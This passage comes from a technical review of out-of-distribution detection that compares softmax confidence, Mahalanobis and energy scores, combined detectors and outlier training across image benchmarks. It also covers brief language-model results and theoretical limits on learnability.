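The near-OOD averages for ImageNet leave out ImageNet-O, whose images were selected in a way that is biased against MSP. With ResNet-50, MSP had an AUROC of 69.8% on ImageNet-O and the rescaled distance had 95.3%. Including ImageNet-O would have reversed the near-OOD ranking of the two methods for that network.

On far-OOD images, the rescaled distance beats MSP on all five networks. On near-OOD images, MSP does better on the three convolutional networks, though sometimes only slightly, and the rescaled distance does better on both transformers. The convolutional results resemble the toy problems, where distance detected the remote class and the softmax score detected the class in the gap.

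Individual datasets show larger differences. When both scores are computed from the same ResNet-50, the rescaled distance detects textures with an AUROC of 98.6%, compared with 78.9% for MSP. On SSB-hard, the rescaled distance has an AUROC of 59.0%, while MSP has 70.7%. A user who chose a detector by its results on textures would therefore have chosen the worse one for SSB-hard.

MSP stays at or above 65% in all 40 comparisons. The complete reversal seen in one toy dataset does not appear on these benchmarks, but the ordinary Mahalanobis distance does fall below chance, to 46.2% on SSB-hard with ResNet-50.

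Yang and colleagues fitted the detectors on a small share of ImageNet, about 13 images per class, which also affects the results. On ViT-B, nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of only 44.8% with this subset but 77.8% with all the training images. The rescaled Mahalanobis distance changed by less than 1 point. A low nearest-neighbour score in this benchmark is therefore weak evidence against distance-based detection in general.

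Many newer papers use OpenOOD, a shared benchmark that specifies which datasets count as near-OOD and far-OOD for each familiar dataset. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) followed its protocol with a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. MSP had a higher AUROC than the Mahalanobis distance on both near-OOD datasets and on three of the four far-OOD ones. On the fourth, textures, the Mahalanobis distance reached 92.7% and MSP 89.9%. The average miss rates (FPR95) were almost equal, at 37.2% for MSP and 38.1% for the Mahalanobis distance.

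With CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, MSP had an AUROC of 87.2% and the Mahalanobis distance had 83.6%. Tajwar and colleagues had found the opposite order on the same pair of datasets, using different networks and training, so the datasets alone do not determine which detector does better.

*RankOOD* (2025) reproduces OpenOOD results for the unfamiliar datasets paired with ImageNet. MSP missed 54.8% of near-OOD images and 35.4% of far-OOD images, while the ordinary Mahalanobis distance missed 79.1% and 61.7%. So the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, which won most of the 2021 comparisons, is a poor representative of density-based detectors today. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) names nearest-neighbour distance and the relative Mahalanobis distance as the strongest distance-based methods on OpenOOD.

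### More classes make MSP worse

Two-dimensional toy problems usually have two classes, while ImageNet has 1,000. Liang, Hou and colleagues show how much the number of classes may matter. They used CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with the names of the classes, so researchers can change the list of classes without retraining the model.

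When all 1,000 ImageNet classes were treated as familiar, MSP missed an average of 78.8% of the images in three unfamiliar datasets. With only 100 of those classes, but the same network and unfamiliar datasets, it missed 49.9%, and the AUROC rose from 77.2% to 90.4%.

Two effects could explain the improvement. A shorter list of classes contains fewer similar pairs, so familiar images are less often ambiguous and the detector can use a stricter threshold. It also contains fewer classes that an unfamiliar image might resemble. Either way, a detector that works well with a few classes may not work well with many, even if the network is the same.

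### One architecture with different training

In *How to train your ViT for OOD detection*, Müller and Hein (2024) compared 296 vision transformers of nearly the same design to find out how much training matters. The networks differed in their pretraining data and in settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step. All were trained last on ImageNet, which served as the familiar data.

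Müller and Hein compared the Mahalanobis distance with the largest logit, a score closely related to MSP. They tested both on unfamiliar images from the near-OOD dataset NINCO and on simple synthetic images such as noise, which should be easy to detect. The table gives miss rates for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet.

| Detector | NINCO | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
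| Largest logit | about 45% to 60% | close to 0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | below 30% for the best networks | from about 0% to 80%, depending on training |

Contrary to what the toy problems suggest, the distance-based detector does best on difficult images that resemble the training data, and with some networks it misses most of the images that look nothing like that data.

The learning rate in the final stage of training strongly affected how often the Mahalanobis distance missed the synthetic images. With a rate of 0.01, the miss rate was around 0% for most networks, but with a rate of 0.03, it never fell below 30%. Some of the networks that failed were among the most accurate classifiers, so high classification accuracy did not rule out failure.

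A likely reason, which Müller and Hein identified in their later work, is that simple images have short feature vectors and therefore small Mahalanobis distances. Short vectors also tend to give small logits, so a detector based on the largest logit flags the same images that the distance-based detector accepts. In Pearce and colleagues' account, a network's weak response to unfamiliar patterns helps softmax confidence detect them, but the same weak response can make detection by an unnormalised distance worse.

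The pretraining data also affected the results. For networks that began as CLIP models, the Mahalanobis distance often missed more than 90% of unfamiliar images, and the largest logit worked better. This complicates the comparison between convolutional networks and transformers, because they may differ in pretraining as well as design.

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) treats failures on synthetic images as a reason to avoid assuming a Gaussian shape. The method divides each class's training inputs into clusters and records the smallest and largest value of each monitored quantity in each cluster. These ranges define a box for the cluster. One score counts how many of a new input's values lie outside the box that fits it best. The monitored quantities include the share of image positions where a filter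 is active, so the detector can detect an unusually weak response.

### Language models

Results for text are scarcer and less clear. *AP-OOD* (2026) notes that detectors for images do not carry over directly to text, because text is a sequence. A language model predicts each word or part of a word in turn, so there is one entropy for every position instead of one for the whole input. A simple score for generated text is the average negative log-probability of its parts:

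−(1/L) Σₗ log p(yₗ | earlier parts, x)

Here x is the input, L is the number of parts in the output, and yₗ is the l-th part. Like entropy, this score measures how confident the model is about its output, not how common the input is.

*Trust The Typical* (2026) compares the energy score, nearest-neighbour distance and Mahalanobis distance as detectors of unsafe text, after fitting them only to familiar text. All three missed more than 80% of the unfamiliar text at the usual threshold. The energy score's AUROC was between 46% and 59%, close to chance. The Mahalanobis distance's AUROC ranged from 22% to 73%, so on some benchmarks it ranked unsafe text as more familiar than safe text.

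The paper attributes the failures to inherent limitations of these methods. But unsafe text can be familiar in form, as when a threat uses common words in an ordinary sentence. A detector that measures unusual wording would miss that threat even if it measured perfectly. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against using these detectors as safety filters than against their ability to detect unfamiliar text.

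*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) tests entropy and Mahalanobis distance inside a language model. It compares them with its own score, which uses sparse autoencoders, networks that describe a model's internal activity using a small number of active features. For each score, the researchers trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar text. The new score was a stronger indicator than entropy and at least as good as the Mahalanobis distance, especially for unfamiliar text that was less obviously different. But the classifiers learned from labelled examples of unfamiliar text, so they could correct a score that ranked inputs in the wrong order, which a detector fitted only to familiar text can't do.

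### Do different detectors miss the same inputs?

Two detectors with the same average score may miss different images. To check for this, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, searched for images that fool one detector and then tested another detector on them. They used CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, and house numbers from SVHN and celebrity faces from CelebA as the unfamiliar data.

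They created new unfamiliar images by rotating, moving or stretching existing ones, by changing their colours, or by using an image generator trained on the unfamiliar dataset. For each detector, they made thousands of small random changes to the transformation's or generator's settings, favouring changes that lowered the detector's unfamiliarity score. They kept the image with the lowest score from each search.

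Detectors that did about equally well on ordinary house numbers differed widely on the other two tests. A version of the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 99.3% on the original images, but 48.4% after the search over colours and 16.9% with the image generator. It was especially likely to accept pink or cyan images. Outlier Exposure trains a classifier to be less confident on a separate collection of unfamiliar images, then uses MSP. Its AUROC fell less, from 99.7% on the original images to 95.3% after the colour search and 62.0% with the generator.

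Images that fooled one detector often fooled others of a similar design. For example, four of the methods used MSP from specially trained classifiers, and images that fooled one of these were more likely to fool the others. Strong detectors with different designs, such as Outlier Exposure and CSI, usually detected the images that the other handled worst. CSI combines several scores on features learned without class labels.

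The Mahalanobis distance was an exception because it also failed on images found by attacking other detectors. A distance-based detector can therefore miss many of the same images as a softmax-based one, even though the two scores measure different things.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about ordinary density-based and entropy-based detectors. None of the MSP detectors used a normally trained classifier, and Yoon and colleagues used some unfamiliar images to tune the Mahalanobis distance. The search also looks for the worst possible images, which may be rare in practice.

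Using unmodified images and ordinary classifiers, Yang and colleagues measured the correlation between the energy score and their own feature score, which ignores the direction of the predicted class's weight vector. Averaged over the unfamiliar datasets, the correlation ranged from 0.05 for Swin-B to 0.30 for WideResNet-40-2. Each score is therefore a poor predictor of whether the other will flag an unfamiliar image as suspicious. A low correlation does not determine how many images both scores miss, because that also depends on each detector's threshold.

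## Does combining density and entropy catch what each one misses?

Density and entropy fail on different inputs, so using both catches some of what each one misses. But false alarms from both scores count toward the same limit, and some unfamiliar inputs look normal by both measures.

### Flagging an input if either score is extreme

In the earlier example of two Gaussian classes centred on (−2, 0) and (2, 0), a combined detector would flag an input if its density is too low or its entropy is too high. If each threshold is set to falsely flag 2.5% of familiar inputs, the combined detector falsely flags just under 5%, because a few familiar inputs cross both thresholds.

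Both thresholds then have to be more lenient. The half-width of the entropy strip shrinks from about 0.43 to 0.23, and the radius of the discs that the density-based detector accepts grows from 2.3 to 2.6. The table shows how much of a new class each detector catches if the class has a standard deviation of 0.3, slightly more than before.

| Centre of new class | Density alone, 5% | Entropy alone, 5% | Either score, 2.5% each |
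|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 0) | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| (0, 6) | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| (0, 0) | 0% | 84% | 55% |
| (4.5, 0) | 73% | 0% | 39% |
| (2, 0.5) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The combined detector catches everything far from the data. It catches about half of the class in the gap and some of the class at (4.5, 0), just outside the familiar region. For each of these two classes, the better single detector catches far more. The combined detector completely misses the class at (2, 0.5) because that class has high density and low entropy.

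The false alarms need not be split equally. With a false-alarm rate of 4% for entropy and 1% for density, the detector catches the whole class at (8, 0) and 76% of the class in the gap, but only 9% of the class at (4.5, 0). Density can catch very distant inputs with few false alarms because their density is below a threshold that hardly any familiar input crosses. The best split therefore depends on which unfamiliar inputs the user expects.

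### Density first, entropy second

Mukhoti and colleagues recommend testing density first, then using entropy only to separate clear from ambiguous inputs among those that pass. The density test can therefore use all of the permitted false alarms. The new class at (0, 0) passes the density test and is treated as familiar but ambiguous. This does little harm if a person reviews ambiguous inputs as well as unfamiliar ones, but the system misses the class if it gives ambiguous inputs the most likely label.

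The rule gets class probabilities from a softmax layer and density from a separate Gaussian mixture, because the best mixture for one purpose may be poor for the other. Mukhoti and colleagues call this an objective mismatch and illustrate it with an example that has three classes and 4% wrong labels.

A one-dimensional example shows how it arises. Two equally common classes have centres at −5 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 1, and 4% of the labels in each class are wrong. An input at 5 should therefore have a 4% probability of carrying the label of the class centred at −5.

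| What the fit maximises | Centres | Standard deviation | Probability of left-hand label at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of inputs | −5 and 5 | 1 | 2 × 10⁻²² |
| Joint density of inputs and labels | −4.6 and 4.6 | 2.2 | 0.007% |
| Probability of labels given inputs (softmax layer) | none | none | about 4% |

The mixture in the first row has the exact density but useless class probabilities. The second row comes from computing a mean and variance for each labelled class, as Mukhoti and colleagues do to fit their mixture. The wrongly labelled inputs widen each Gaussian so much that the density at 0, in the empty gap, is more than 10,000 times too high. Keeping the softmax layer fixes the class probabilities, but wrong labels can still distort a density fitted class by class.

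### Reading a density from the logits

The energy score is an attempt to obtain a density from the classifier itself. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as

E(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)

and flag inputs with high energy. If the exponential of each logit really were the joint density of input and class, E(x) would be −log p(x). The score is closely related to MSP:

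log MSP(x) = E(x) + maxᵢ sᵢ

Unlike MSP, energy depends on the overall level of the logits. In one example, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number have top probabilities of 1.00 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

Ordinary training does not make that level a measure of density. The cross-entropy loss for an input with label y is

−s_y + log Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)

Adding a number c to every logit lowers the first term of the loss by c and raises the second by c, so the loss stays the same while the energy falls by c. *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) points out that c can be different for every input, and *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (2025) proves that this shift can make the energy arbitrarily high or low.

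Two classifiers for the Gaussian example illustrate the problem. Both output the exact class probabilities, so they have the same loss.

| Logits | Energy at (2, 0) | Energy at (8, 0) | Energy ranks inputs like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ and −2x₁ | −4.0 | −16.0 | Entropy |
| log p(x, right) and log p(x, left) | 2.5 | 20.5 | Density |

The distant point (8, 0) looks more familiar than a class centre under one classifier's energy score and much less familiar under the other's. Nothing in training favours one classifier over the other.

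Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar inputs because it raises the logit of the correct class, which usually dominates the sum. With two classes, moving the logits from 0 and 0 to 3 and −3 lowers the energy from −0.69 to −3.00. But the gradient of the loss raises the correct logit by exactly as much as it lowers the others in total, so the energy falls here because the gap between the logits widens, which is the same change that raises confidence. Nothing in the loss raises the energy of inputs absent from training.

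The energy score still works well on some networks. For a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues reported an average miss rate (FPR95) of 33.0% over six unfamiliar datasets, compared with 51.0% for MSP. Average AUROC rose by only 1 point, to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on textures and house numbers. On a similar network, Mukhoti and colleagues found that the energy score's AUROC was within about half a point of entropy's on all three unfamiliar datasets.

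### Adding a virtual class

*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) adds to the energy score some of the information that the logits leave out. The method shifts the origin of feature space so that the constants in the final layer disappear, then finds the directions in which the training features extend furthest from that origin. It keeps 1,000 directions for networks with more than 1,500 features and 512 for smaller ones. The residual r(x) is the length of what remains of an input's feature vector after removing its components along those directions. A large residual suggests an unfamiliar input.

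They then treat the residual as evidence for an extra class and give that class a "virtual" logit:

s₀ = α r(x)

The constant α is the average of the largest ordinary logit in training divided by the average residual, which puts the two on the same scale. The detector's score is the softmax probability of the virtual class. It ranks inputs in the same order as

α r(x) + E(x)

so, as *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) also notes, ViM adds a scaled residual to the energy score.

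Suppose the average largest logit is 10 and the average residual is 5, so α is 2. An image with an energy of −10 and a residual of 5 gets a virtual-class probability of 50%. An image with the same energy but a residual of 8 gets 99.8%.

The table gives AUROC values for BiT, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. OpenImage-O is a varied collection of 17,632 images that people checked one by one.

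| Score | OpenImage-O | Textures | iNaturalist | ImageNet-O | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 84.8% | 81.1% | 84.5% | 63.6% | 78.5% |
| Residual | 80.6% | 97.7% | 76.8% | 81.6% | 84.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 83.1% | 97.3% | 85.7% | 80.4% | 86.6% |
| ViM | 91.5% | 98.9% | 89.3% | 83.9% | 90.9% |

ViM beats both energy and the residual alone on every dataset, so the two catch different images. ViM helps less when unfamiliar images have short residuals. On iNaturalist, where the average residual is the shortest of the four datasets, two other detectors beat it.

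BiT is also the network most favourable to ViM. ViM had the highest average AUROC on all six networks that Wang and colleagues tested, but it led the next-best detector by 4.3 points on BiT and by 0.2 to 1.7 points on the others.

### Adding standardised scores

A simpler method is to put two scores on the same scale and add them. Whether this helps depends on how informative each score is and how strongly they are correlated. Suppose both scores are Gaussian, and unfamiliar inputs average one standard deviation higher than familiar ones on each. Either score alone then has an AUROC of 76%. The sum has an AUROC of 84% if the scores are uncorrelated, but only 78% if their correlation is 0.75. If the scores are uncorrelated and one contains no information, the sum has an AUROC of 69%, which is worse than the 76% from the informative score alone.

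CORE, by Yang and colleagues, is designed to keep the correlation between its two scores low. It combines the negative energy with their direction score, which uses only the part of the features perpendicular to the predicted class's weight vector. CORE subtracts each score's average on familiar training data, divides by its standard deviation, and adds the results. A low sum marks an input as suspicious.

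For each network, the table gives the average AUROC over eight unfamiliar datasets. It includes the Mahalanobis distance on features rescaled to length one, which had the best average of the 16 existing detectors in the comparison.

| Network | Energy | Remainder's direction | CORE (sum) | Rescaled Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.3% | 75.3% | 82.1% | 81.1% |
| WideResNet-40-2 | 77.2% | 76.3% | 80.8% | 80.9% |
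| ResNet-50 | 82.0% | 84.3% | 86.7% | 82.5% |
| ViT-B | 79.3% | 82.3% | 84.3% | 84.1% |
| Swin-B | 84.0% | 88.2% | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Mean | 80.6% | 81.3% | 84.9% | 83.6% |

The sum beats the better of its two parts on every network, by 1.8 to 3.6 points. Its lead over the rescaled Mahalanobis distance averages only 1.3 points, and most of that comes from ResNet-50. CORE still misses 59% of unfamiliar images at the usual threshold, compared with 62% for the rescaled distance.

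Yang and colleagues attribute CORE's success to its two parts failing almost independently, because they come from perpendicular directions. But perpendicular components can still be strongly dependent, as the horizontal and vertical coordinates of points on a diagonal line are. The measured correlation between the two parts is better evidence. It was 0.30 and 0.40 on two pairs of datasets, whereas it reached 0.75 for NNGuide, which multiplies the energy score by similarity to the nearest training features.

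They also describe the sum as flagging an input if either score is abnormal, but a very normal value of one score can cancel an abnormal value of the other. They tested a smooth version of the minimum, which comes closer to flagging an input if either score is low. Its mean AUROC was 83.8%, against 84.9% for the sum. Taking the maximum, which flags an input only if both scores are low, gave 82.7%. So it seems worth combining moderate evidence from both scores, which an either-or rule can't do.

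CORE does worst on unfamiliar classes that closely resemble familiar ones. When a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 was tested with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, CORE's AUROC was 77.4%, while energy alone reached 79.2%.

### Why the gains are inconsistent

Li and colleagues tested the simplest combination of the two kinds of detector, the sum of the normalised Mahalanobis distance and MSP. The sum beat both individual scores on textures for some networks, but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM did not consistently beat the Mahalanobis distance and MSP either, and for vision transformers on ImageNet-OOD it was about as good as the Mahalanobis distance or worse.

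These results are compatible with the gains other researchers report. Li and colleagues used the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, which performs poorly on many networks unless the features are first rescaled. Adding a poor score to a good one can make detection worse, as Yang and colleagues found with ComboOOD, which adds the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest-neighbour distance. ComboOOD had the best AUROC of all on ResNet-18, at 87.7%, but only 71.2% on ViT-B, where the nearest-neighbour distance failed. With all the training images instead of 1%, it reached 83.7% on ViT-B.

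A good combination therefore typically adds a few percentage points if both scores work on the network. A user can't check this from familiar data alone, because a score's AUROC also depends on the unfamiliar inputs. No combination can recover information that the features have lost through overlap.

### Training on outliers

No combination of density and entropy detects the class at (2, 0.5), but training the classifier with examples of similar inputs would make that class detectable. Outlier Exposure adds a collection of outliers to the training data and trains the classifier to give every class the same probability on them.

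Liu and colleagues instead use outliers to adjust the energy, adding a penalty when a familiar input's energy is above one limit or an outlier's is below another. The penalty depends on the level of the logits, which ordinary training does not constrain. With outliers from a collection of 80 million small images, the average miss rate of their CIFAR-10 network fell from 33.0% to 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for Outlier Exposure.

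What such training teaches a network is close to a density ratio. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start from a program that only has to tell familiar inputs from outliers. With unlimited data, the best possible program outputs

p(in | x) = 1 / [1 + λ p(x | out) / p(x | in)]

where λ is the number of outliers per familiar input. This ranks inputs exactly as the ratio of the two densities does. For plain density, the outliers are in effect uniform noise. Bitterwolf and colleagues consider this a reason for its poor results on images, because learning to tell photographs from noise teaches little about other photographs.

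They then work out what a classifier learns from Outlier Exposure. With K classes, its ideal class probabilities are

p*(y | x) = p(in | x) p(y | x, in) + [1 − p(in | x)] / K

The detection score is the largest of these probabilities, and it combines a density ratio with the classifier's confidence. Like entropy, it can fail to separate ambiguous familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. With ten classes, an ambiguous familiar input with p(in | x) = 0.95 and a top class probability of 0.50 scores 0.48, while an input that is probably unfamiliar, with p(in | x) = 0.40 and a top class probability of 0.99, scores 0.46.

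Energy training ideally ranks inputs by p(in | x), which ambiguity does not affect. That ranking is best if the unfamiliar inputs follow the same distribution as the training outliers. If they don't, including the classifier's confidence makes the score less dependent on the choice of outliers. In Bitterwolf and colleagues' experiments, all these methods performed similarly when trained identically, so the difference between 3.3% and 8.5% may be due to training details.

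### What training on outliers costs

Outliers help detect only unfamiliar inputs that resemble them. In the Gaussian example, the small disc that catches 95% of a tight new class at (2, 0.5) would catch less than 1% of that class if it were at (2, −0.5) instead.

Li and colleagues found the same pattern with photographs. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an additional "unfamiliar" class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in that class but failed to put hamsters and mice there, which are more like porcupines than cups.

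Outlier Exposure can also reduce accuracy on images that the classifier should still recognise. Li and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with Outlier Exposure, using part of the collection that Tiny-ImageNet was drawn from as outliers. Outlier Exposure improved the detection of most new classes, though not of handwritten digits. But it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on mildly shifted images of the familiar classes, such as blurred or noisy photographs and photographs from other collections. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images also fell.

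The ideal solution that Bitterwolf and colleagues derive would not have this drawback. It adds the same amount to the probability of every class, so the likeliest class stays the same, but its margin over the others can become very small. If p(in | x) is 0.05 for a blurred cat and the top class probability among ten classes is 0.90, the ideal output is about 14% for "cat" and just under 10% for each other class. A small error in a real network can then change the label.

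Liu and colleagues report that energy training barely changed accuracy on familiar images. They fine-tuned a trained network for ten passes through the data, whereas Li and colleagues trained with outliers from the start, for a hundred passes. The loss of accuracy may therefore depend on the method. But Liu and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary familiar images, so accuracy on shifted ones could still have fallen.

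### Distributions that no score can detect

Zhang and colleagues prove that any detector that scores each input with a single number fails on some unfamiliar distributions, even when the familiar distribution is known exactly. The proof excludes degenerate cases in which the number almost always identifies the input.

The proof constructs an unfamiliar distribution for a given score. Many inputs share each value of the score, so the construction can change which inputs produce a value while keeping that value as common as it is among familiar inputs. At any threshold, the detector then flags the same share of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so its AUROC is 50%.

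In the Gaussian example, density and entropy together still miss some unfamiliar inputs. Both scores stay the same when an input is reflected in the horizontal or vertical axis. Reflecting every familiar input into the upper right quarter of the plane therefore produces a different distribution with exactly the same combinations of density and entropy. No sum, threshold or trained rule that uses only these two scores can distinguish the two distributions better than chance.

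Someone who knew about this distribution could flag the upper right quarter and reach an AUROC of 87.5%. That detector would be useless against other unfamiliar distributions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that comparing detectors makes sense only after specifying which unfamiliar distributions matter. The proof doesn't show that undetectable distributions are common in practice, and the quarter-plane example is artificial.

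### When familiar data are enough

More recently, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, study which assumptions about the unfamiliar distribution make detection possible. The algorithms they consider have access only to familiar samples and some general facts about the possible pairs of familiar and unfamiliar distributions. In their framework, detection is learnable if an algorithm can get as close as desired to the lowest possible error rate.

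They distinguish a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, some pairs of distributions may require far more data than others, and the algorithm has to decide when it has seen enough. In the strong form, one sample size works for all pairs.

| Known facts about the distributions | Weak form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|
| They do not overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known minimum width separates them | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
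| They do not overlap, and one has a density of known smoothness | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| They do not overlap, and the familiar region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| As above, and the familiar distribution has a density | Yes | No, even with a known maximum size |

The result for distributions that do not overlap disproves an earlier conjecture. A perfect detector exists for every such pair, but any finite set of familiar samples is compatible with many pairs, and an algorithm can't determine which pair is correct.

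A gap between the familiar region and all unfamiliar inputs solves this problem. If every unfamiliar input is more than a distance τ from the familiar region, any input within τ of a training input must be familiar. An algorithm can accept those inputs and reject the rest, which is the same as thresholding nearest-neighbour distance at τ. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms disappear as the training data fill the familiar region.

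The amount of data needed can be enormous, though. Suppose the familiar region is a cube with sides of length 1. Dividing it into cells of diameter τ and having one training input in each is enough to guarantee no false alarms there. With τ = 0.1, this takes about 200 training inputs in two dimensions and 10¹⁵ in ten.

These results are consistent with Zhang and colleagues' proof because they exclude distributions that overlap the familiar data completely, like the one in the quarter-plane example. For the same reason, they don't help with the class at (2, 0.5). For a detector that works on a network's features, the gap also has to exist in feature space.
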